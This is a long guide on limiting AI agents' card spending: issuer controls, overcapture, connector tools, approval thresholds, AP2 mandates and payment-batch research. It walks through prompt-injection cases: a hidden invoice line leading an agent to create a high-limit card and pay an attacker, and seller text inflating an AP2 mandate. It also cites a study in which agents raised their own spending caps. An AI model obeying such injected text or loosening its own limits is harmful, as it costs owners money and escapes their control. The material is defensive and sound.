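According to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, when a purchase passes the issuer's own checks, Stripe can also request approval from a server that the owner runs. The server has two seconds to approve or decline, so a program has to decide rather than a person. If the owner hasn't connected a server, Stripe approves the purchase.

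The issuer learns little about what the agent is buying. A sample request in Stripe's *Issuing for agents* contains the amount and the merchant's name, category code, city and country, along with notes the owner attached to the card, such as an order number. It doesn't list the items. Card rules can therefore limit how much the agent spends, where and when, but they can't block a gift card while allowing printer paper from the same shop.

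The table compares the controls in Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, Mercury's *Agent cards* and Privacy's help pages. A dash means the company's guides to these cards don't describe the control.

| Control | Stripe Issuing | Mercury agent cards | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per purchase | Yes | – | Yes |
| Cap per period | Yes | Daily, weekly or monthly | Daily, weekly, monthly, yearly or total |
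| Single use | Yes, or a chosen number of payments | – | Yes |
| Merchant lock | Private preview, on request | Available for Mercury's virtual cards | Yes, set by the first purchase |
| Merchant category | Yes | – | Paid plans only |
| Merchant country | Yes | – | – |
| Live approval by the owner's server | Yes | – | – |

### What each control stops and misses

A cap on each purchase stops a single large mistake, such as the order for 144 notebooks at $4 each, but doesn't stop the agent from making many smaller purchases. A monthly cap limits the total but lets the agent spend the full amount in one order on the first day. An owner can combine the two, for example $100 per purchase and $200 per month. When two caps overlap, Stripe applies the stricter one.

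Stripe's caps are easy to set up wrongly. A cap on one category of merchant, such as stationery shops, doesn't block purchases in other categories, so the owner also has to list the categories she allows. If she sets no cap, Stripe applies a default of $500 a day, which adds up to $15,000 over 30 days, or three-quarters of the studio's money. If she caps only stationery, the default seems not to apply, because it covers only cards without a cap. The agent could then spend up to $10,000 per purchase in any other category if the balance behind the card was large enough.

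A single-use card closes after one payment, so a thief who copies the number from a shop's records normally can't use it. The agent can still make its one payment to the wrong shop or for the wrong amount, unless other rules prevent it. Ramp's *Virtual cards for AI agents* (2026), a guide from a company that sells such cards, therefore overstates the protection when it claims that limiting a card to a single transaction eliminates any risk of error or overspending.

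Issuers also differ on what counts as the one payment. Many merchants first test a card with a request for $1 or less. Privacy closes the card after the first approved charge above $1 or 24 hours after an approved $0 test, according to its guide *Single-Use Cards*. Stripe doesn't count a test of up to $1 that the merchant never collects, so the card stays open, according to its *Issuing lifecycle controls*.

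This difference matters if the agent signs up for a free trial. The first real charge a month later would fail on a Privacy card that passed a $0 test, but would go through on a Stripe single-use card. *Create Single Use Virtual Cards*, a guide from the card issuer Fluz, advises adding a lifetime cap and a closing date if a second charge would be a real loss.

An expiry date limits the damage from a forgotten card. An agent's card for one order of supplies could expire after an hour. But expiry doesn't reliably end a subscription, because Stripe still permits recurring charges on expired cards. To stop those charges, the owner has to cancel the card. Even then, a merchant can collect any payment that Stripe approved before the cancellation.

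A merchant lock limits a card to one seller. It is the best protection if the card number leaks, which is a risk because the agent usually has to handle the number. Once an agent retrieves card details from Mercury, the details are in the agent's software and on the AI platform that runs it, outside Mercury's secure storage.

Mercury lets the owner permanently lock a card to a merchant chosen from a list, according to its *Adding a merchant lock*. A Privacy card instead locks to the first merchant where it is used, according to *Merchant-Locked Cards*. If the agent first uses the card at a fake shop, it locks to that shop. The owner can prevent this by making the first purchase herself.

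A merchant category code is a four-digit code that identifies for the issuer the type of business charging the card. Stripe gives the example of a travel agent's card that works only at airlines and hotels. Category rules block purchases from other types of business, but they allow every merchant with a permitted code, including a fake shop registered as a stationery business. A country rule blocks foreign merchants, which may include a legitimate software company that bills from abroad, but it doesn't stop domestic fraudsters.

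Live approval is the most flexible control because the owner can write her own rules. Her server could keep a list of the three permitted shops, check that the amount matches an order she expects, and refuse a third purchase within an hour. If the server doesn't answer in time, Stripe follows a fallback setting she chose in advance. She should set it to decline, although legitimate purchases will then fail whenever her server is down. The agent also must not have access to the server, because an agent that can edit the list of shops can approve its own purchases.

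### The studio's two budgets

The studio needs one card for the subscription and one for supplies.

| Card | Monthly cap | Where it works | Who enters the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $60 | The software seller | The owner, once |
| Supplies | $200 | Three shops | The agent, at each checkout |

The subscription costs $49, but a cap of exactly $49 could block a legitimate renewal. Sales tax of 10 percent would raise the charge to $53.90. *Lifespan and FAQ of our single-use cards*, from the business card issuer Spendesk, explains that a payment can fail even when the budget matches the price, because the merchant also ran a small test charge. A $60 cap leaves room for the tax and a small test charge.

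It also allows a price rise to $59, which the owner wanted to review. With Stripe or Privacy, she could add a cap of $55 per purchase. Mercury's agent cards have only daily, weekly and monthly caps, so with Mercury she would have to compare each month's charge with the old price. Since the software company keeps the card on file, she can type the number into its website herself without showing it to the agent.

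The supplies card is harder to set up because most merchant locks cover one shop. On Stripe, the owner could use live approval with a list of three shops. She could also set up three cards, one for each shop, that share a $200 limit, because a cap on a cardholder applies across all of that person's cards. With Mercury or Privacy, she would have to divide the budget among three locked cards, for example with caps of $80, $60 and $60. Before choosing Mercury, she should check that she can lock an agent card to a merchant, because Mercury's guide to these cards mentions only spending limits.

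The worst case is now $260 a month, or 1.3 percent of the $20,000 that an agent with a full login could spend. At the same assumed rate of 0.005 successful attacks a month, the expected monthly loss falls from $100 to $1.30 (0.005 × $260). If the agent never sees the subscription card's number, an attacker can probably take only the $200, and the expected monthly loss is $1.

These figures exclude the $3,800 invoice, which the agent can only propose paying. They hold only if someone notices the problem within a month. If nobody checks for a year, the worst case is $3,120.

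#### When the cap resets

A monthly cap may cover a calendar month or the previous 30 days. Request Finance's *What spending controls are available for cards?* describes a card whose cap covers a calendar month. On such a card, the agent could spend the whole allowance on the evening of January 31 and again the next morning, so the studio could lose $520 across its cards within hours.

With a rolling window, each purchase counts against the cap until a set time has passed, so the agent can't spend more than $260 in any 30 days. Privacy uses a rolling window, according to *How do Privacy Card specific spending limits work*. But a strict 30-day window can block a legitimate renewal. If the software company charges $49 on February 1 and again on March 1, only 28 days have passed, and the $98 total exceeds the $60 cap, so an issuer has to allow some leeway for monthly bills.

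Stripe's documents are inconsistent about when a spending limit resets. Its guide to agent cards mentions a rolling period, while its page on spending controls describes date-based periods that start at midnight UTC. Midnight UTC is late afternoon in California, so a monthly cap may reset there before the last business day of the month is over. The owner should test this or ask Stripe before relying on either description.

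A weekly cap reduces the month-end problem. If the supplies card allowed $50 a week, the agent could spend at most $100 in the days around a reset, compared with $400 under the calendar-month cap. But it couldn't place a single $120 order, and it could spend $250 in a month that touches five weekly periods.

### Where the limits leak

#### Payments the cap doesn't cover

The card's cap applies when a payment is authorized, but the merchant can sometimes collect more at settlement without a new authorization. This is called overcapture. It is common where the final price can change after the order, such as when an online grocer substitutes a product, according to *Overcapture a payment*, a guide from the payments company Checkout.com.

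Airwallex, a card issuer, lists in *Handle Overcaptures* how much it has to accept above the authorized amount. Restaurants, bars, taxis and hairdressers can collect up to 20 percent extra, and hotels up to 15 percent. Car rental companies can add 15 percent or $75, whichever is greater. For most other purchases made without presenting the card, such as online orders, the limit is 15 percent.

The studio could therefore spend $230 on supplies instead of $200, which raises the worst month to $290. A cap of $173 would keep supplies below $200 even with the full 15 percent added. The subscription probably isn't affected, because the tolerance applies to payments the cardholder starts, and the software company starts the renewal.

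Some merchants collect more than the tolerance allows. In an example from Stripe, a merchant gets approval for $75 and collects $92, almost 23 percent more. The owner can dispute the extra $17 but must submit the dispute within 110 days of the payment clearing.

Merchants can also submit a payment without requesting authorization, which is called a force post, so the issuer can't apply the cap. In Stripe's example, a single-use card closes after a $15 purchase, but a $5 force post arrives later and the network's rules require Stripe to pay it. Mercury warns that a force post can also get past a merchant lock. There is no good figure for how often this happens. It is harder than using a stolen number because the attacker would need to control a business that accepts cards, but the only remedy for the card's owner is to dispute the charge.

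#### Purchases that arrive together

A cap also depends on an up-to-date spending total, and Stripe's can lag by up to 30 seconds. If the agent places two $150 orders within that time, Stripe may approve both, allowing $300 of spending on a card with a $200 limit. A person would rarely shop this fast, but software can place many orders in 30 seconds.

A cap on each purchase still works in this situation because it doesn't depend on the total. The owner can also limit the money behind the cards. Stripe deducts each approved amount from the balance that funds the cards and holds it until settlement. If she keeps only $260 there and adds money by hand each month, purchases should fail when that money runs out. This also prevents the double spending around month end. But Airwallex warns that overcapture can push a balance below zero. An automatic top-up would remove the protection.

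#### Shops and categories that sell too much

Category rules are often broader than they sound. Privacy's "Health & Wellness" category includes pharmacies, dentists, spas and barbers, according to *Category-Locked Cards*. A card locked to that category so that an agent can refill a prescription would also let the agent pay for a massage.

Category rules, which Ramp presents as a way to stop agents from buying gift cards, block merchants that sell only gift cards, but supermarkets and stationery shops sell them too. An attacker could get the agent to spend $200 of the supplies budget on a gift card and send him the code, which he could use almost like cash.

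An agent that can read the owner's email might also get around the category limit on a Privacy card. When Privacy declines a purchase because of its category, it emails the owner a link that allows the next transaction with that merchant. Unless Privacy asks her to log in first, the agent might follow the link and make the purchase. She should have card notices sent to an address that the agent can't open.

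A card locked to one merchant can still buy almost anything if that merchant is a marketplace. *Merchant-Locked Cards* explains that Privacy recognises merchants by the description they send with a charge and accepts slight variations. For example, Amazon's own sales and its marketplace sales carry different descriptions, but the same locked card can pay for both. The agent could use a card meant for printer ink to buy a television part or a gift card from an unknown seller. If one of the studio's three shops is a marketplace, the owner should give that shop's card the smallest cap or have a person approve its orders.

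#### Bad purchases within the rules

An agent or a thief can also spend the allowance in amounts too small to trigger a notice. Robinhood, a brokerage that launched an agent card in May 2026, lets customers request a notice when the agent spends more than a chosen sum (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood launches agentic trading, announces credit card for AI agents*). With the threshold at $10, twenty purchases of $9.99 would use $199.80 of the studio's budget without triggering one.

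Some issuers can limit the number of purchases as well as the amount. *Velocity controls* describes such a limit at Cross River, a bank that supports other companies' card programmes. If the studio normally places four orders a month, a maximum of six would allow two extra orders and stop the other 14 small purchases. The monthly cap already limits the money lost, so the main benefit is fewer charges to find and dispute.

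No card rule can stop the agent from ordering 144 notebooks at $1 each from a permitted shop. Live approval would help only if the owner's server already had a record of the order's expected cost. Otherwise someone has to check the order before the return deadline. For a $200 budget, it is probably enough for one of the four people to read the order confirmations once a week.

### Why the agent shouldn't control its own cards

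All of these limits assume that the agent can't change them. Some connectors, which give an AI model access to another company's service, break that assumption. Anthropic's *Privacy.com*, a page in its directory of connectors for Claude, lists ten tools:

| What the tools do | Tools |
|---|---|
| Show cards and transactions | get_card, list_cards, list_transactions |
| Reveal a full card number | get_pan |
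| Stop a card | pause_card, close_card |
| Rename a card | update_card_memo |
| Create a card or loosen its limits | create_card, unpause_card, update_card_spend_limit |

Suppose the studio connects its agent to this service to check spending. An attacker hides a line in an invoice claiming that the supplies card has stopped working and that the agent should create a new card with a $2,000 limit. The agent calls create_card, retrieves the number with get_pan and pays the attacker's shop. The original card's $200 cap doesn't block the payment because the agent used the new card.

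The owner's loss then depends on any limit on the whole account. Privacy has such limits, and *Transaction didn't go through?*, the company's list of reasons for declining a payment, includes a separate message for exceeding one. But an account limit has to cover everything the owner buys, so it is usually much higher than the limit on one agent's card.

The agent needs some of these tools. Reading transactions is useful for bookkeeping, and an agent that can pause a card can stop a suspicious charge while the owner is asleep. At worst, pausing the card interrupts a legitimate payment. If the owner can't turn off the three tools in the last row, she should give the agent a card number without the connector. She also has to recheck the list from time to time, since Anthropic warns that it doesn't control which tools a developer offers and can't verify that they won't change.

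Only a person using Mercury's web or mobile app can create a Mercury agent card, change its limit or unfreeze it, and the customer can't turn these protections off. An agent can still create ordinary virtual cards through the API, but it can't retrieve their numbers.

On Stripe, the owner has to arrange the separation herself. If her account has the necessary access, an agent connected through Stripe's MCP server can create cards and cardholders. A cap shared by one cardholder's cards then offers little protection, because the agent could create a second cardholder without that cap. Stripe also suggests having an agent watch for unusual charges and freeze the card. Requests to freeze a card go to the same address as requests to change its limit. The agent that monitors spending should therefore be separate from the one that shops, and neither should have a key that can raise a limit.

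Letting an agent request cards can be reasonable, because a new card for every purchase, limited to the exact price and expiring soon after, is more restrictive than a $200 card that stays open all month. In the design Ramp describes, the agent requests a card with certain limits, and the issuer checks the request against the company's policies before creating it. This is safe as long as the policies include a limit on total spending across all the agent's cards and the agent can't edit them. Without a total limit, the agent could request a hundred small cards to get around the limits on each card.

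Newer products divide this control differently. In Stripe's announcement *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Hill explains that an agent using the Link wallet requests a one-time card for a stated amount and merchant, and a person approves each request before the agent gets the card number. The Paypers' *Sunrate launches Agentic Card for AI agents* describes a business card that lets agents create and manage cards while the company controls limits and approval policies. Corpay's agents can also generate cards, according to The Paypers' *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI agent payments*. With Cardless AI, the cardholder gives the agent a virtual card and sets the limit, according to The Paypers' *Cardless launches Cardless AI for credit cards*.

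| Product | Who starts the process of creating a card | Who controls the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury agent cards | A person | A person |
| Privacy with its Claude connector | A person or the agent | A person or the agent |
| Stripe Issuing | A person, or an agent with access | Anyone with a key that can update cards |
| Link wallet | The agent | A person approves each request |
| Robinhood | The customer, who connects an agent | The customer |
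| Sunrate | The agent or the company | The company |
| Corpay | The agent | The company |
| Cardless | The cardholder | The cardholder |

Most of these descriptions come from the companies themselves, and several of the products are new. Before buying one, the studio should ask whether the agent can create a second card after reaching the limit on the first.

### What virtual cards cost

Merchants bear part of the cost of single-use cards. Link's one-time cards count as commercial cards, which usually carry higher interchange, the fee the merchant's side pays the issuer. Merchants have complained to Visa and Mastercard about this, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Mint. If the difference were one percentage point, a shop would pay $2 more on $200 of supplies. The studio would probably use a business card anyway, so the shops it buys from would notice little change.

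Single-use cards also make returns harder for merchants, because a shop normally refunds the card that paid, and that card has already closed. Stripe says that cancelled cards can still receive refunds in several situations, and that the money often goes to a bank account or a replacement card. A merchant-locked card that stays open is simpler for supplies that the studio may want to return.

Single-use cards also fail on some ordinary orders. A shop that sends an order in two parcels may charge separately for each, and the issuer will decline the second charge because the card has closed. Spendesk lists split charges and test charges among the common problems with its cards. The failed payment does little harm, but someone has to create another card and work out which parcel the shop has charged for.

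Some merchants refuse virtual cards, especially prepaid ones. TBC, a small card provider, says in *Why was my prepaid Mastercard or Visa card transaction declined?* that some merchants block all prepaid cards and that its own cards don't work for subscriptions such as Spotify. The studio should check that the software seller accepts its virtual card before cancelling the old one.

A card also doesn't help if a company turns away the agent, as JPMorgan and Amazon have done. United Airlines has said it will stop personal AI assistants from using its systems to book tickets, Mint reports.

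Privacy's free cards each lock to one merchant. A card for a whole category of merchants requires the $5 monthly plan, and a card that works at any merchant requires the $10 plan, according to *Why do I have to use a new virtual card*. On $200 of supplies, these plans add 2.5 or 5 percent to the cost. Three free cards would be cheaper and safer for the studio, if the owner doesn't mind dividing the budget among them.

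### Setup checklist

1. Create a separate card for each job, using the issuer's own app or website. Don't ask the agent to do it.
2. Set the monthly cap slightly above normal spending, with room for tax and small test charges. Add a cap per purchase if the issuer offers one.
3. Find out when the cap resets and how quickly the issuer updates the total.
4. Lock the card to its merchant. If the first purchase sets the lock, make that purchase yourself.
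5. Enter subscription cards on the seller's website yourself, so that the agent doesn't need the number.
6. Remove every tool that lets the agent create cards, raise limits or unfreeze a card. Check again when the connector changes.
7. Keep only about a month's spending in the balance behind the cards, if the issuer uses one, and turn off automatic top-ups.
8. Send alerts for all purchases and declines to a phone or inbox that the agent can't read.
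9. Test the limits. Lower the cap to $5 for a few minutes and try to buy something for $10, then restore the cap and try a cheap purchase at a shop that isn't permitted. The issuer should decline both.
10. Compare the settled charges with the orders every month, and write down the deadline for disputes.

*How to Safely Give OpenClaw (or Any AI Agent) Spending Power*, Privacy's guide to agent cards, recommends pausing a card when something looks wrong and closing it only after investigating. Pausing first makes sense for the supplies card, because a pause stops new purchases and the owner can undo it. If she suspects someone has copied the number, she should close the card.

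| Sign of a badly limited card | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The cap is several times a normal month's spending | One mistake or attack could cost far more than the job requires |
| Spending reaches the cap every month | The agent is buying things nobody needs, or the cap is too low for the job |
| Honest renewals keep failing | The cap leaves no room for tax, a test charge or a shorter month |
| The issuer declines a charge from an unknown merchant | The number has leaked, or the agent has gone outside its list of shops |
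| A merchant collects more than the issuer approved | The final price changed, or the merchant made an error |
| An expired card still has charges | A subscription is continuing, and the owner needs to cancel the card |
| The account has a card or a higher limit that nobody remembers setting | The agent, or someone who controls it, can change the limits |

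## Approvals and signed payment instructions

A spending limit caps how much an agent can spend but doesn't show that the owner wanted a particular purchase. The studio's $200 cap would allow an order for 144 notebooks at $1 each, even though the studio needs only 12. To show that a purchase is wanted, a person can approve the payment before the money moves. She can also sign a mandate in advance. A mandate is a record of what the agent may buy or pay, which sellers and payment companies can check.

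### Where to set the approval threshold

The studio's owner requires her approval for every payment above $500. The agent can buy the $49 subscription and up to $200 of supplies without asking her, so only the $3,800 invoice needs approval. The card limits still apply, so a $300 supplies order fails even though it is below the approval threshold.

She can estimate a sensible threshold by comparing the cost of a check with the loss it prevents. Suppose a check takes five minutes of her time, worth $5. If one payment in 100 is wrong, she catches 80 percent of the wrong ones, and the studio could not have recovered the money, the check pays for itself on payments above $625:

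$5 ÷ (0.01 × 0.8) = $625

These numbers are invented, but they show how the thresholds depend on the error rate and on how much can be recovered. If one in 20 payments to new payees were wrong, the threshold for new payees would fall to $125. If the studio could recover half of its mistaken payments, both thresholds would double.

An agent can stay under a per-payment threshold of $500, for example, by splitting a $3,800 payment into eight payments of $475. The threshold should therefore also apply to the total that one payee receives over a period such as 30 days.

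The amount of a payment shouldn't be the only trigger for human approval. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from the identity company ChainIT that lets an agent pay alone within set bounds. A new payee, a changed account number, a larger amount or an irreversible type of payment sends the request to a person. By this standard, a $90 wire to an unknown account needs more attention than the twelfth $49 renewal. Blackburn and colleagues argue that requiring a person to confirm every payment would defeat the purpose of delegating.

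### What the person approving has to see

For the supplier invoice, the owner needs to see the payee's name, the full account number, the amount, the type of payment and whether she could reverse it. The screen should also show whether the studio has paid this account before. She needs the original invoice next to these details, not just the agent's summary of it. Even if everything matches, the invoice may be fake, so she still has to call the supplier.

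The owner's approval has to apply to one exact payment. Otherwise the agent could show her one account number and send the money to another. In the ChainIT design, software computes a hash, a short code derived from the payment's details, including the payee, account, amount, payment type, invoice and expiry time. Changing one digit of the account number produces a different code. The owner approves the payment with that code. Just before the money moves, the payment system computes the code again from the instruction it is about to send, and stops if the two codes don't match.

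Businesses had this problem before they used AI agents. Blackburn and colleagues point out that two managers can approve payments on a screen, and their company can then send the bank a file that doesn't match what they approved.

### Why habitual approval is weak

Suppose an employee approves 20 payments a day and one in 1,000 is wrong. She will see a wrong payment about once every 50 working days. Clicking "approve" without reading would almost always be fine, so she has little reason to keep reading. An owner who approves one invoice a month can check it properly, which is another reason to keep $49 renewals out of her queue.

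On November 4, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for examiners to evaluate how banks use AI in their ordinary business. The framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), takes its title from the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the framework's four illustrative risk tiers as follows.

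| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly with some or full autonomy; hard to reverse; high financial or customer impact | Autonomous payment agent, instant credit decisions, release of fraud holds |
| 2: High | Acts directly or strongly influences decisions while a person monitors it; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted loan underwriting, messages an agent sends to customers |
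| 3: Moderate | Supports decisions that a person must approve; limited sensitive data; reversible | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos |
| 4: Low | Takes no direct action; sees no customer or financial data; a person has full control | Internal productivity tools, general questions from employees |

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a system's tier may depend on the possible consequences, how much agency the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

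One agent can also fall into different tiers for different jobs. If a bank used the studio's agent, buying supplies without approval would resemble Tier 1 in autonomy, though the $200 cap keeps the impact small. Preparing the supplier invoice would be closer to Tier 3 because a person must approve it, but only if she actually checks it. If she approves everything without checking, the agent in effect decides where the $3,800 goes.

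Crowell & Moring report that the OCC warns against reducing the human role to "a nominal click". A reviewer may need enough expertise, information, time and authority to reject, change or stop an action, according to a legal analysis in the National Law Review. Large volumes of approvals can undermine the review, as can monitoring that leaves too little time to step in.

The framework also covers what happens when review fails. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) lists kill switches for agents that act incorrectly among its main themes. Banks may also need records showing when people approved or stopped an action. If a reviewer has approved 5,000 requests and rejected none, the requests may all have been good, or she may not be reading them. A business could check whether she is reading them by occasionally adding a harmless test request with a wrong account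 number.

The framework creates no new legal duties, even for banks, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Its description of a competent reviewer is a useful standard for a design studio, even though the framework doesn't apply to design studios.

Requiring approval offers no protection if the agent can approve its own requests. In *I-HITL* (2026), Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues found that AI agents sometimes raised their own spending caps. Approvals should therefore be given on a device the agent cannot operate, such as a separate phone.

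### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google first released in 2025, defines signed mandates for purchases by agents. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases made while the user is away. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products and prepares the purchase.
- The merchant sells the goods.
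- The credential provider checks the user's permission to pay and issues a payment token for the purchase.
- The merchant's payment processor collects the money.
- The trusted surface is the screen on which the user reads and approves a mandate. A language model must not run it.

Suppose the studio's agent uses AP2 to order $120 of printer paper while the owner is at her desk. A checkout mandate proves to the merchant that she authorized the purchase, and a payment mandate proves to the payment companies that she authorized the payment.

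1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a record of the checkout.
2. The agent asks the credential provider which payment methods are available and chooses one.
3. The agent prepares both mandates. Each contains a hash of the merchant's signed checkout.
4. The trusted surface shows the owner the contents. Once she approves, her own key or one held by a trusted agent company signs the mandates.
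5. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a token limited to this purchase.
6. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the checkout it signed, then asks its processor to collect the $120.
7. The merchant and the processor return receipts, which both sides can use in a dispute.

Because both mandates contain the same hash, nobody can use the owner's approval of the paper to charge her for a different basket.

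If the owner will be away, she signs "open" mandates first. These state her conditions, such as a $200 budget and three permitted payees, and identify the agent's key. When the agent later finds the paper, it uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for that exact purchase. The merchant and the credential provider check that the closed mandates satisfy the open ones. If the paper costs $220, they should reject the purchase even though the agent's signature is valid.

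AP2 doesn't change what the card network and issuer do, so a spending cap on the studio's card still applies. A mandate is evidence of what the owner approved, but that doesn't determine its legal weight in a dispute.

### How Visa, Mastercard and Stripe differ

Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay are the card networks' own schemes, and both use agentic tokens. The network matches the token to the real card before asking the issuer for approval, and the owner can cancel one agent's token without cancelling her card. Visa has focused more on the user's budget, and Mastercard more on registering agents.

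With Stripe's Link, the user instead approves each purchase before the agent gets a one-time card number. Link can also use the networks' tokens, so the three products overlap.

| Scheme | Who runs it | How the user's wishes limit a payment | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | Card network | A token can carry limits and purchase details | Available through Link; no reliable public count of payments |
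| Mastercard Agent Pay | Card network | A token can carry limits and purchase details | Available through Link; no reliable public count of payments |
| Link | Stripe | The user approves each purchase | Muse can pay with it; the number of payments is unclear |
| AP2 | Anyone who implements Google's protocol | Merchants and payment companies check signed mandates | No complete public deployment when Aviv and colleagues tested it |

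Link has the clearest route to ordinary consumers because Muse supports it. Meta's figures imply that more than 2.5 million people had shopped with Muse within about six weeks, but they don't include how many paid through Link. How widely the networks' tokens spread also depends on card issuers, and some, such as JPMorgan, have been slow to adopt them.

Link would ask the studio's owner to approve every order for supplies. A network token with limits could let the agent buy them without asking her, if her card issuer and the shops support it. None of the three card products could pay the $3,800 invoice if the supplier wants a bank transfer.

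### A $50 camera and authority for $80

A valid signature shows that a mandate hasn't changed since it was signed, but the mandate may never have reflected the user's wishes. Aviv and colleagues built their own AP2 test system to study this weakness.

In the main example, a user asks an agent to buy one camera for no more than $50 while she is away. One part of the agent's software, a consent agent, is supposed to warn her if a mandate goes beyond her request. But a software update has changed the consent agent's instructions, and it now accepts exceptions that seem justified.

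According to the seller's catalogue, a $50 purchase may need authority for up to $80, and the payee will be decided at checkout. The seller's pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee. The agent copies this into the mandate, which permits a payment of up to $80 to anyone. The consent agent accepts the seller's explanation. The approval screen describes a camera expected to cost $50, with some "headroom". The user approves the mandate and leaves.

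The seller then charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid. The user pays $30 more than her limit, and the mandate appears to show that she agreed. The seller's text only has to make a higher limit look normal, without containing an instruction to disobey her as an ordinary prompt injection would.

The attack needs all three weaknesses, so fixing any one of them would stop it. Aviv and colleagues recommend the following:

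- Ordinary code with a fixed rule, rather than a language model, should decide when a mandate needs a warning. The company should also record and approve every change to the agent's instructions.
- The seller's text may state a price or fee but may never raise the user's limit or remove a restriction.
- The trusted surface should show the exact maximum and state clearly if the mandate names no payee. It should reject a maximum above the user's limit.

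An owner who signs an open mandate should therefore check the largest amount it permits rather than the expected price. The studio's supplies mandate should state the $200 limit, the three shops and an end date.

The researchers demonstrated four other attacks on their test system.

| Weakness | What the attacker gained | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| The agent confused a competitor's tool with a similarly named official one | Payment functions reserved for the credential provider | Tie each tool to one server and check the caller's role on every request |
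| A payment platform stored all its merchants' approvals together | A payment token belonging to a rival shop's customer | Record which merchant each approval belongs to and check it |
| The agent accepted a look-alike address for the protocol | A switch to an older version with weaker protections | Accept only an exact match |
| The payment companies trusted risk information from the agent | A stolen card that avoided an identity check | Accept risk information only from an authorized source that signs it |

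These attacks and the camera example cover the eight most serious of the 48 threats the researchers identified. To rank the threats, they averaged a standard security score with a score for risks specific to agents, both out of 10, and multiplied the result by 0.97 because they had working demonstrations rather than real-world attacks. The threat from misleading text that reaches the agent before signing, such as the camera seller's catalogue, scored 7.2:

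(8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 7.2

Eight outside experts rated samples of the threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings (92.5 percent) fell in the same severity band as the original. The scores are therefore fairly consistent, but they don't measure how often attacks happen. The researchers also built a scanner for companies that adopt AP2. With all its checks switched on, it found 14 of 18 weaknesses across four versions of the test system, so a clean scan wouldn't prove that a product is safe.

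The tests did not include the card networks and issuers, whose fraud checks might have blocked some of the payments. The results show that the attacks can work in a plausible AP2 system, but do not establish that they have worked on a commercial one.

### Batches of payments that change

Approvals can also go out of date. The City University of New York once replaced a $544 check, but someone cashed the original before the university stopped it. The university never recovered the money, according to a state audit cited in *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies how much money an agent under an attacker's control could misdirect while the old and new instructions are both valid.

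In one example, a business approves payments of $12,000, $4,000, $4,000 and $4,000. It also approves an alternative recipient for each payment but allows at most one alternative to be used. It then decides to change the recipient of the $12,000, but the payments fall due before the payment system can verify that decision.

The business could cap the total that goes to alternative recipients, but the cap has to be at least $12,000 to allow the change it wants. The agent can then send the $12,000 to the old recipient and all three $4,000 payments to alternative recipients while staying within the cap, so the whole $24,000 goes to the wrong recipients.

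ActWithin limits the number of changed payments instead of their total value. If only one payment can go to an alternative recipient, the agent can misdirect at most $16,000, which is the old $12,000 payment plus one of the $4,000 payments. No other rule can do better without access to the business's current decision. The same payments would be correct if the business had chosen to change that $4,000 payment, so a rule that blocked them would also block a plan the business had approved.

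The general formula covers changes of recipient that leave the amounts the same. Suppose up to *q* payments may change, where *q* is at most half the number of payments in the batch. *H* is the sum of the *q* largest payments, and *S* is the sum of the next *q* largest. *K* is the largest total, not exceeding *H*, that the agent can make from payments outside the *q* largest.

Worst case with a cap on the amount: *H* + *K*

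Worst case with a limit on the number: *H* + *S*

In the example, *H* and *K* are both $12,000 and *S* is $4,000. The two limits give the same result if all the payments are equal or if at least half of them may change.

Zheng and colleagues calculated worst-case losses for payment batches built from 356,613 simulated transaction amounts. In batches of 16 to 64 payments, with a quarter allowed to change, limiting the number of changed payments reduced the loss by 16.2 to 16.9 percent. On a smaller set of test amounts, the reduction was 10.1 to 12.5 percent. When only one payment could change, the reduction was only 2.6 percent for simulated batches of 32 and 1.3 percent for batches of 64.

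They also tested both limits once, locally, with software from MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet. The batch had eight payments, up to two of which could change. Both limits allowed all 37 approved versions of the batch. The largest amount an attacker could misdirect fell by 13.7 percent, from 93,962 to 81,056 units of test currency.

ActWithin works in the laboratory and has a mathematical guarantee, but nobody has measured how it performs with real money or connected it to AP2. The guarantee holds only if the payment system keeps a correct count. If a business has time to verify the current plan before paying, that is the better option, because it removes the risk completely in the researchers' model. For the studio's single invoice, the owner only has to cancel the old request before approving a corrected one.

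### Two requests against one limit

Simultaneous requests can exceed a limit on total spending. Suppose several agents share a budget that has $5,000 left when two $4,000 requests arrive together. If the system checks both requests before recording either, it approves both because each is below $5,000, and the agents spend $8,000.

The system can prevent this by reserving money as soon as a request passes the check.

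| Event | Budget left without reservation | Budget left with reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the requests | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| The first request passes | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| The system checks the second request | $5,000, so it passes | $1,000, so it fails |
| After the payments | $3,000 overspent | $1,000 |

The check and the reservation have to be a single step that no other request can interrupt. Otherwise the system could still check both requests against the same $5,000 before reserving any of it for either. In practice, the system makes the second request wait while it handles the first.

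If the first payment fails, the system should release the $4,000 it reserved. If the connection drops and nobody knows whether the payment went through, the system should keep the money reserved until the outcome is confirmed. Blackburn and colleagues require this in their design, because releasing the money too early would let another request spend it while the first payment was still on its way. However, an unresolved payment can then block legitimate ones for hours.

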